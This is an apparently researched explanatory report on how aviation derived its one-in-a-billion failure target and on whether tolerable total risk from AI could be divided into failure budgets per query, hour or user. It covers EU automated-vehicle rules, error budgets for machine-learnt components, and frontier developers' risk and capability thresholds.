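# Dividing a tolerable total risk from AI into failure budgets per use

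## What is a failure budget, and how did aviation derive one?

A failure budget is a limit on how often a system may fail in a defined way, stated per unit of use. The best-known one comes from civil aviation. Regulators expect each failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of flight. The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, and designers of new airliners still work to it.

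General-purpose AI models have no comparable figure, and some researchers think they should. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all demand evidence of safety, yet none of them puts a number on acceptable risk. They propose to borrow aviation's method in two stages. An authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Statistical tests then place an upper bound on the system's real failure rate. (The tests they have in mind cover a model's own random errors and leave attackers aside.)

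Somebody still has to choose the number in the first stage. One way is to take the total harm a society will tolerate from a widely used model and divide it by the amount of use. The result would be a limit per query (a single request to the model), per user, or per agent-hour (one hour of operation by one copy of an AI agent). Whether anyone can do this division for a general-purpose model is an open question. Aviation is the obvious place to start, partly because its method is often cited and often misunderstood.

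### The terms and the arithmetic

Risk tolerance is the amount of a stated harm, usually per year, that a society or its regulator accepts from an activity. Exposure is the amount of use over which risk accumulates, counted in units such as flight hours, queries, users or agent-hours. A failure condition is a defined state of a system, caused by one or more failures, with a stated severity of effect. An example is the loss of every cockpit display while the pilots are flying in cloud. "A fault in the electronics" is too vague to qualify because it doesn't specify an effect.

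Harm given failure is the expected harm once a failure has occurred. If the harm is a single event, such as a crash, harm given failure is the probability that the failure leads to that event. The failure budget is the highest probability of a given failure that the regulator allows per unit of exposure. Aviation engineers have a close equivalent, the "quantitative safety objective". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines it as an acceptable upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight, usually normalised by exposure.

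The quantities fit together like this:

failure budget = risk tolerance / (exposure × harm given failure)

The formula rearranges an equation in which expected annual harm equals the amount of use, times the chance of failure per unit of use, times the harm per failure. Regulators outside aviation use the same factors. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration combines the likelihood that a medical device malfunctions, the likelihood that the patient is harmed, and the number of patients exposed.

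In an invented example, a country accepts two deaths a year from faulty valves in gas stoves. Households run their stoves for a total of 40 million hours a year, and one valve failure in fifty kills somebody. The budget is 2 / (40,000,000 × 0.02), or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is one valve failure for every 400,000 hours of cooking. If every valve failure were fatal, the budget would have to be fifty times smaller. If the two deaths had to cover several ways a stove can kill, the country would have to split them among those failure conditions before setting a budget for the valve.

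A budget stated as a failure rate per hour limits the risk to each user but not the total number of deaths per year. A household that cooks for 400 hours a year runs a yearly risk of 400 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.02, or one death in 50,000 years of cooking. Across 100,000 such households, that is two deaths a year. If the number of households grows tenfold and the valves stay equally reliable, each household's risk is unchanged, but the health ministry counts twenty deaths a year. A tolerance stated per year limits that count, so the permitted hourly rate must fall as use grows. People who ask for "an acceptable level of risk" often leave it unclear which of these limits they want.

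### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The fullest step-by-step account is in *System Design and Analysis*, advisory material from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European regulators coordinated their rules before the present EU agency took over. It starts with the accident record. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes had been happening about once per million hours of flight, a heavily rounded figure based on data.

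About 10 percent of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics, electrics and flight controls, rather than from weather, crews or structures. This figure is also based on experience, but only loosely. According to the historical appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the British regulator "roughly estimated" the share while writing the Concorde standard in the 1960s. Multiplying one accident per million hours by one in ten gives one system-caused accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

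The JAA thought it reasonable that new designs should do no worse than the existing fleet, so it made the observed 10⁻⁷ the limit on the combined risk from all of a new airliner's systems. This was a policy choice and did not follow from the accident record. A regulator could have asked for a tenfold improvement, or tolerated some decline in safety in exchange for supersonic travel.

Regulators took the last step because the target for the whole aircraft was hard to check. Analysts couldn't tell whether a design met 10⁻⁷ until they had quantified the risk from every system and added up the results, which the FAA calls onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely, and gave each an equal share of the target, which is 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹. The JAA says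 the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily".

The famous figure is based partly on accident data and partly on convention, and even the data are less firm than they look. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, written for the International Federation of Airworthiness, puts the starting rate in the 1970s at roughly four accidents per million hours from all causes. Ten percent of that is four per ten million, and Vincent says regulators deliberately set the target lower, at one per ten million. His starting rate may differ from the European text's because the two accounts cover different periods or causes. The difference affects what the target means, since it keeps the existing rate in the European text but requires a fourfold improvement in Vincent's account. It hardly matters for the figure itself, which is only accurate to an order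 of magnitude.

The equal split is mathematically sound because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Safety analysts often use this sum as a cautious approximation, as MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an essay on a mathematics website, explains. A hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each therefore have a combined probability of at most 10⁻⁷. In recent work on AI risk, *CENTRY* (2026) divides an overall failure probability equally among three components and all the time steps of a forecast, because this is easy to apply when there is no principled reason to favour one component over another. It also acknowledges that an equal split may be inefficient. The split doesn't tighten the limit on a component that could easily be made far safer than its share requires,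 or loosen the limit on one that can't quite meet its share.

The assumption of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions is the weaker part of the derivation. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk is three times the original target even though every individual budget is met. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the conditions. Vincent remarks that only a few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as unrecoverable loss of control. Dividing those few by the system responsible produces many more. In practice, most conditions probably fall well below their limit, which leaves slack in the total, but the number was assumed so that nobody would have to add up the individual risks.

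Regulators took an accident rate per flight hour from past accidents and divided it by a number of failure conditions. They did not start from the number of crashes a nation would tolerate each year, and neither a yearly total nor the size of the fleet appears in the derivation. The probability of harm given failure also drops out, because a catastrophic condition is catastrophic by definition and the factor is close to one. As a result, an industry that doubles its flying can double its expected accidents without exceeding any budget. The FAA adds that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

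Aviation therefore offers no precedent for deriving AI failure budgets from a tolerated yearly total. The arithmetic is valid, as the stove example shows, but it requires a forecast of use, which aviation's derivation did not need, and aviation's record doesn't prove that this approach works.

### Severity classes and the rule against single failures

The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, of August 2024, sorts failure conditions into five classes, of which catastrophic is the most severe. It pairs each class with a term for how likely such a failure is allowed to be and a range of probabilities.

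| Class of failure condition | Typical effects | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
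| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, crew too burdened to be reliable, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, normally with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The permitted probability falls by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity. One can read the table as the basic formula with harm given failure divided into coarse steps. The FAA asks for no calculation for minor conditions because ordinary industry practice already meets the figure.

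The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, revised the binding regulation, which requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable". The numerical limits come from the circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply and leaves manufacturers free to propose another. The FAA calls a condition extremely improbable if it is "not anticipated" to arise even once in the combined service lives of every airplane of that type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies 60,000 hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of one given condition over those 60 million hours is 0.06, so "not anticipated" seems a fair description. If all hundred conditions were at their limits, though, the expected number of catastrophes would be six. The description therefore fits each condition individually but does not mean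 that a type will never crash because of its systems.

In addition to the probability limits, aviation has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one component or connection will fail on any flight, and show that the airplane survives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the classic example: a manufacturer must demonstrate that the aircraft can still climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of the take-off, even if the engine has a superb reliability record. The FAA allows an exception where any knowledgeable person would conclude that a failure simply would not occur, but it forbids the use of probabilities in making that judgement. On the same question, the JAA says that even an extensive service history without the failure "can never be enough".

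This rule also makes the tiny numbers attainable. Engineers design systems so that a catastrophe requires two or more failures, then multiply their probabilities, rather than trying to prove by experiment that a single part fails only once in a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a one in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the primary device fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The product is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and engineers can establish each factor with ordinary evidence.

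Multiplying the probabilities of failures is valid only if the failures are independent. Failures that share a cause, called common-cause failures, can happen together far more often than the product of their probabilities would indicate. One fire, for example, can burn two hydraulic lines that run through the same compartment. Under the FAA's definition of a single failure, any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as one, and so must not be catastrophic. Analysts look for shared causes by examining the airplane zone by zone, then studying outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and then checking for shared errors in design, manufacture and maintenance.

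### What "per flight hour" averages over

A probability per flight hour is an average over a fleet, not the probability for any given hour. The FAA defines it as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur in the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. In practice, analysts work out the average length and profile of a flight, calculate the probability of the failure condition on such flights, average it over the relevant period, and divide by the average flight's length in hours.

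Regulators deliberately set the threshold per flight hour because, according to MathPages, they wanted to hold deaths per passenger-mile steady. If a catastrophe kills everyone on board, the number of passengers cancels out of that ratio, and because large jets all cruise at roughly the same speed, miles are roughly proportional to hours. A single hourly threshold can therefore apply to both an airplane that makes one-hour flights and one that makes ten-hour flights.

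The unit of exposure can still mislead when risk doesn't accumulate with it. A companion essay, MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, compares two systems. The first has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second has a hazard of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour during the first half hour of each flight and none afterwards. On ten-hour flights, both have a 10⁻⁸ chance of causing a catastrophe per flight, which averages 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. On two-hour flights, the first still averages 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the second averages 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit. The second system's average rises, even though the system is unchanged, because its risk depends on the number of take-offs, and an airplane on two-hour flights makes five times as many in the same hours.

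The FAA's present guidance is stricter with cases of this kind. When a failure condition arises only in a certain phase of flight, the FAA tells analysts to divide the probability per flight by one hour, not by the length of the whole flight. The take-off system would then count as 10⁻⁸ per hour on either airplane and would fail the requirement on both. Anyone who proposes an AI failure budget per query or per agent-hour faces the same problem of finding a unit that the harm scales with.

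An average can also hide a few dangerous flights among many safe ones, because a part can fail unnoticed and stay failed for months, leaving the airplane one further failure away from disaster. Until 2024, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airplane with this weakness, and the FAA says that inadequate standards for hidden failures contributed to some past accidents and incidents. The revised regulation adds separate limits for catastrophes that need just two failures, one of which may stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must be no more than one in 1,000, and once it is present, the remaining risk must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. An example in the FAA's circular combines a hidden failure with probability 4 × 10⁻³ and a second failure with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Their product is only one in a billion,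 but the combination is unacceptable because the hidden failure is more likely than one in 1,000.

### What the number cannot establish

Calculating 10⁻⁹ is not enough for a manufacturer to comply. The FAA describes a design that meets the figure as providing "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". Component failure data are seldom precise, so the table gives orders of magnitude, and a result up to three times the limit can still pass for the two strictest classes. The manufacturer must also justify each assumption in the analysis about how parts fail and how long faults stay hidden. If service history shows that a failure condition can occur, that evidence overrides a calculated 10⁻⁹.

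The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight crews' mistakes. Analysts may assume that pilots respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the required response doesn't overload them. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the design or the task. The FAA also exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, because evacuations unfold in too many different ways for anyone to assign a probability. It says it has been unable to define scenarios against which a manufacturer could show compliance, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment instead.

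Software has no assigned failure probability either, and this is the most important exception for AI. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can observe. A mistake in a specification or a program is a systematic fault, which is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever, and only when, its trigger occurs. The JAA states that it is not feasible to assess how many software errors, or what kinds, remain after design and testing, and that its probability methods therefore do not apply directly to software.

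Regulators rely here on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Developers write down all the requirements, including those added by safety analysis, and check that they are complete and correct. They then verify that the design meets the requirements and that a fault in one part cannot spread. The process becomes more demanding as the effect of a malfunction gets worse, so the severity classes also set how much scrutiny a piece of software gets. Exhaustive testing can still be enough for simple systems. The FAA turns to development assurance where such testing is impossible because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical because there are too many tests to run.

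Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. They report that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software. But DO-178 is a process standard. Aviation has a numerical budget for the failure of a flight control function, while regulators declined to ask for a failure rate for the software inside it, which is the part of an airliner that most resembles an AI model.

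That does not rule out numerical budgets for AI. Unlike the writers of a specification, the developers of a trained model expect it to be wrong some of the time, and they can sample its errors, though rarer errors are harder to sample. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* applies aviation's quantitative objectives to machine-learnt components. But this extends the aviation method to something it did not originally cover, and the extension needs its own justification.

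### The conditions that made the division workable

Regulators turned to probabilities in the 1960s, first for automatic landing and then for Concorde. By then, airliners had flown enough hours, and crashed often enough, for people to use the record to estimate the accident rate and the rough share of accidents caused by system failures.

Aviation could also list what might go wrong. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which asks what would follow if each function of the airplane were lost or misbehaved. At the level of the whole airplane, the answers don't depend on how anyone builds the function, so the list stays short even when the machinery is complicated. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an airplane near the ground. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading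 information and loss of the prediction. A complex system can therefore have a failure budget if its function is narrow enough for engineers to say what failure means.

Aviation also bounded the conditions of use. An airliner has an approved flight envelope, and the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for many of the events it may meet there, such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a gust at the design limit and 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight for a fire in a cargo compartment. Designers of automated systems use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a system is designed and approved to operate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows why a failure rate means little unless that domain is specified. If a railway system detects people on the track with a sensitivity of 99.9999 percent, it misses at most one in a million in the expected environment, but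 its miss rate is different in other environments.

The calculations also did not have to account for attackers, who can look for the weakest point in a design and try repeatedly. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider outside events such as icing, lightning and birds, but its definition of these events expressly excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

The regulators could later check their assumptions against what happened in service, although opinions differ on how well they have done so. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it judges that airliners remain acceptably safe under the combination of fail-safe design, engineering judgement and numbers. Vincent, however, writes that there is no systematic process for checking that a safety assessment's assumptions hold over the working life of an aircraft type, even though new aircraft could supply the data cheaply. Investigators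 may reopen an assessment after an accident, he notes.

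## Which AI systems already have a failure target per hour of use?

Driverless vehicles in the European Union come closest to having a failure target per hour of use. The suggested limit in EU law is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but it appears only in a footnote, and manufacturers may choose another measure. Researchers have also calculated targets for two braking systems, one for aircraft and one for cars, but only as worked examples. All of these systems have a narrow task, so they show how far aviation's method can be applied to software that learns from data.

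### The European figure for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements an automated driving system must meet before authorities approve it for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two hubs, and vehicles that park themselves.

Annex II of the regulation requires the manufacturer to keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk. The Commission defines that as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. Paragraph 7.1.1 requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art.

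In a footnote to the words "existing accident data", the Commission writes that an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, "could be considered" when such systems first come to market. The footnote cites current EU data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars but doesn't show the calculation. A manufacturer must define criteria but doesn't have to use this figure. It may use other metrics and methods if it can demonstrate the absence of unreasonable risk.

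The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. Most of the amendment concerns automated parking, where the Commission was preparing to lift its cap on vehicle numbers. It added fixed requirements for automated parking but no new failure rate. A self-parking vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or lies in its path. The 2022 rules contain similar requirements for ordinary roads. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at walking pace. These requirements apply regardless of the probabilities the manufacturer calculates, as does aviation's rule against single failures.

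The European figure happens to equal the limit that aviation regulators set on the combined risk from all of an airliner's systems. However, the European figure counts deaths, while aviation's limit counts catastrophes caused by system failures, and a single catastrophe may kill hundreds of people.

The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour also isn't a failure budget yet, because it leaves out how much harm each failure causes. Suppose that one in every thousand failures to notice a pedestrian ends in a death, and that the manufacturer can allocate the whole 10⁻⁷ to this kind of failure. The budget is then 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³, or one missed pedestrian per 10,000 hours. If one miss in ten were fatal, the budget would shrink to one per million hours. An engineer therefore needs to know how often misses are fatal, as well as the overall target, to work out how good the pedestrian detector has to be.

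### How manufacturers can compare a vehicle with the figure

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), voluntary guidance from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. It suggests that a manufacturer compare its vehicle with the most similar human-driven service, so a robotaxi would be compared with taxis and an automated shuttle with buses. The manufacturer can also change the unit to deaths per kilometre or per trip if that suits the data better.

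The average accident rate is a questionable benchmark because it describes the whole transport system, and a shuttle on a hospital campus has little in common with a truck on a motorway. Accident statistics also mix careful drivers with all the others, and the people involved in fatal crashes are not typical of careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could respond by setting itself a more ambitious threshold. They also point out that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and say it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time. In aviation, regulators decided that new airliners should be at least as safe as the old fleet. European vehicle rules use a similar comparison but let the manufacturer choose the benchmark, which it must then defend to the approval authority.

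The manufacturer first shows that the vehicle meets the explicit requirements, such as the one about pedestrians. Some risk remains in unusual situations that those requirements don't cover, or where a collision may be unavoidable. The manufacturer estimates this residual risk for each scenario, combines the estimates into one figure for the vehicle in its operational design domain, and compares that figure with the reference value.

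Engineers can produce the estimates by simulation. They run each scenario many times while varying its details and the sensor errors, then weight the results by how often the scenario occurs on real roads. Two invented scenarios show why the weights matter. In the first, a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van once in every 50 hours of driving, and one such encounter in a million is fatal, which contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. In the second, a truck tyre lies on the road just beyond a bend once in every 100,000 hours, and one such encounter in a thousand is fatal, which contributes 10⁻⁸. An encounter with the tyre is a thousand times more likely to be fatal, but the tyre adds only half as much to the total because it is 2,000 times rarer.

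Ciuffo and colleagues warn that "simply adding residual risks up" can lead to wrong conclusions. They link this to the remaining dangers arising mostly under rare conditions, and they recommend supporting the numbers with qualitative arguments. One mistake is to leave out the weights, but even a weighted sum can be wrong. If "wet road" and "darkness" are separate scenarios, a crash on a wet night may count twice, which makes the total too high. The more dangerous error is to miss a scenario entirely, because the total is then too low.

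The guidance also describes a way to divide a target into parts that road tests can check. It works when a dangerous failure requires several weaknesses to occur at once, and the design gives engineers reason to believe that those weaknesses are statistically independent to some degree. Suppose a vehicle misses a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both do, and the target is one miss per million encounters. If the sensors fail independently, each may miss one pedestrian in a thousand, which is far easier to check. The calculation no longer holds if wet snow covers both sensors at once. Aviation's hundred equal shares avoid this problem because each of those failure conditions is catastrophic by itself, so their probabilities add rather than multiply.

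### Mobileye's stricter target

Five years before the European rules, researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, argued for a much lower figure. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the risk of human driving at about 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. They thought society would accept self-driving cars only if that rate fell a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹. Confirming such a rate by driving alone would take about a billion hours, so they proposed formal rules for driving decisions and a sensing system made of several nearly independent parts.

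Their target is a hundred times stricter than the European figure, even though it starts from a human death rate of 10⁻⁶ rather than 10⁻⁷. Almost all of the disagreement is about how much safer than people a machine should be, which can't be determined from accident data.

Crash records can at least show how a fleet compares with an hourly target, but operators usually publish them per mile, and the conversion depends on speed. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the European figure allows one death per 200 million miles and Mobileye's target allows one per 20 billion. A fleet that has driven a few hundred million miles would provide some evidence about the first and almost none about the second. An hourly limit is also easier to meet at lower speeds. If two vehicles cause the same number of deaths per mile, the one driving half as fast causes half as many per hour.

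### From an aircraft's target to a model's error rate

A limit on deaths or system failures must still be translated into a requirement that a model's developers can test. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does this for an aircraft emergency braking system. The system uses a camera and a neural network to look for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and alerts the crew when they approach a restricted area.

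The system only backs up the pilots, who watch for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes the loss or malfunction of its alert as minor, with a top-level limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which is a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this to allow for an average of two signs per flight leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

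The network doesn't have to spot the sign in every picture. It examines twelve images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

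Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The failure probability reaches the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.02 percent, when p is about 0.124. The paper rounds this down and requires the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten. At that error rate per image, the system's failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Twelve images from one approach show the same sign in the same light, so dirt that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the twelfth. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all twelve images or in none. The system would then fail on one approach in ten, 500 times more often than the budget allows, even though the network meets its requirement of one miss in ten images.

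The paper acknowledges that the images are not independent. It says the formula can be used to set requirements but not to verify them, so developers would have to test the component on realistic sequences of images. Without those tests, the error rate per image guarantees little. The example also leaves out false alarms, and the paper says its requirements are too optimistic until the example includes them.

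### A regulator's budget for automatic brakes

Levy and Perl illustrate their two-stage proposal with an automatic emergency brake for cars, whose camera must recognise pedestrians. A public authority, not the developer, would set the limit, whereas the European driving rules let the manufacturer define the criteria. For the brake they adopt aviation's 10⁻⁹ per operational hour and treat it as a total to divide among the ways the camera can fail:

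P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

In this formula, δ is the authority's limit, εᵢ is one kind of disturbance to the image, and ωᵢ is the exposure weight, or how often the car meets that disturbance. The three disturbances are glare, a scratched lens and the constant electronic noise of an ageing sensor. The source gives no numerical weights for glare or scratches, so the ones in this table are invented.

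| Disturbance | Share of operating hours | Permitted failures per hour while present | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All three | | | 10⁻⁹ |

The brake is allowed to fail 400 times more often with a scratched lens than under ordinary noise because scratched lenses are rare. This is more flexible than aviation's equal shares, but it makes the total depend on the weights. If lenses are scratched ten times as often as the regulator assumed, the total rises to 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ even though every permitted rate in the table stays the same.

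In the second stage, the developer takes images in which the network has correctly recognised a pedestrian, disturbs them slightly in many random ways, and estimates how often its output changes. A statistical bound on that estimate must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Because the test starts from images that the network gets right, it leaves out pedestrians whom the network would have missed even without the disturbance. It also yields a probability per image, which Levy and Perl compare directly with a limit per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean as many as 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The aircraft example shows the kind of step needed to get from errors in single images to failures of the whole function.

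Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept. They report no field data and no certificate for a real product, and they say full validation would need a deployed system and repeated certification as its software changes. Their equation is a sensible way to add up risk, but nobody has yet used it to show that a brake meets the one-in-a-billion target.

### What makes an hour of operation a useful unit

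All of these proposals assign a failure probability to learned software, which aviation regulators declined to do for ordinary programs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) defends this step. It accepts that a learned component's faults are systematic, but argues that a hidden fault still has a probability of being triggered, because the inputs that trigger it arrive with some frequency. Developers can expect such faults to remain in learned components and can estimate statistically how often use will trigger them.

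The estimate holds only for the kind of use that the tests sampled. Kläs and colleagues illustrate this with a detector of stop signs for German public roads, which may overlook a sign without warning in at most 0.002 of cases. Some cars will cross into France, and Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test all such situations in a representative way, so the calculation assumes that the detector always fails in them. If they make up 0.0005 of all cases, the failure rate within the intended scope must be at most

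(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Cases outside the scope use a quarter of the budget, before counting any mistakes the detector makes on German roads. If those cases reached 0.002, they would use the whole budget, even if the detector scored perfectly in the tests.

In the European rules for automated vehicles, the limits on use matter as much as the numerical failure target. The European Commission requires an automated vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), such as heavy rain or the edge of a permitted area, and to stop safely when it reaches them. One hour of driving within those boundaries is then reasonably comparable with another, and engineers can estimate the mix of situations it contains.

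Vehicles also produce the counts of collisions and operating hours needed to calculate a failure rate. Under the reporting rules that Ciuffo and colleagues explain, a manufacturer must report without delay any collision in which somebody needs medical assistance while the automated system is driving. It must also report to the approval authority every year, and the guidance expects these reports to include the total distance and operating time. Regulators can divide the collisions by the hours to check whether the vehicle is as safe on the road as predicted, without looking inside the neural network. They can also compare the result with the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

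## Has anyone said how much total risk from AI is tolerable?

No government, standards body or developer appears to have set a tolerable total risk for general-purpose AI. Some have said how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but not how often they would accept one, so regulators have no total to divide among uses.

### What laws and company policies contain

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they would identify the thresholds at which risks from advanced models become severe. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they intended to do so before the next summit, in France. Sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable.

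California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish assessments of risks that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The law sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that signatories must apply criteria for accepting a risk and add a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities the model gains after testing, abilities that testing failed to bring out, and safeguards that users get around. Developers may express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate", or in a table that pairs a probability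 of "X-Y%" with damage of "X-Y EUR", where the developer fills in the numbers.

The developers haven't stated a total either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and none documented how it had set its tolerance. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

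Stelling and colleagues assessed only published commitments, so a company could have a more exact, unpublished limit. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or capability-based.

### Why developers set limits on capabilities instead

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which an AI system must not raise by more than Y percentage points the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or halt. One of OpenAI's is the ability to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Only a risk threshold can supply the total for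 a failure budget, because a capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm to expect.

Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because they are easier to check. A company can give a model a set of tasks before release and score the results. To estimate risk, it would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Governments hold much of that information, and there are few past incidents to learn from. The terms also cause some confusion. In 2023 OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it had not defined them by likelihood and severity.

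Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

In an invented example, 40 groups a year try to shut down a city's water supply, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. That gives 0.004 expected shutdowns a year. A regulator will tolerate an increase of 0.004, so an AI company sets its capability threshold at the test score where experts think its model would double each group's chance. But if the model also makes such attacks so easy that the number of groups doubles, the expected number rises to 80 × 0.0002, or 0.016. The increase is then 0.012, three times what the regulator agreed to, even though the model has just reached the threshold.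 A capability threshold can therefore reliably stand in for a risk threshold only while the other assumptions in the risk model, such as the number of groups, remain true.

### The case for risk thresholds, and the case against

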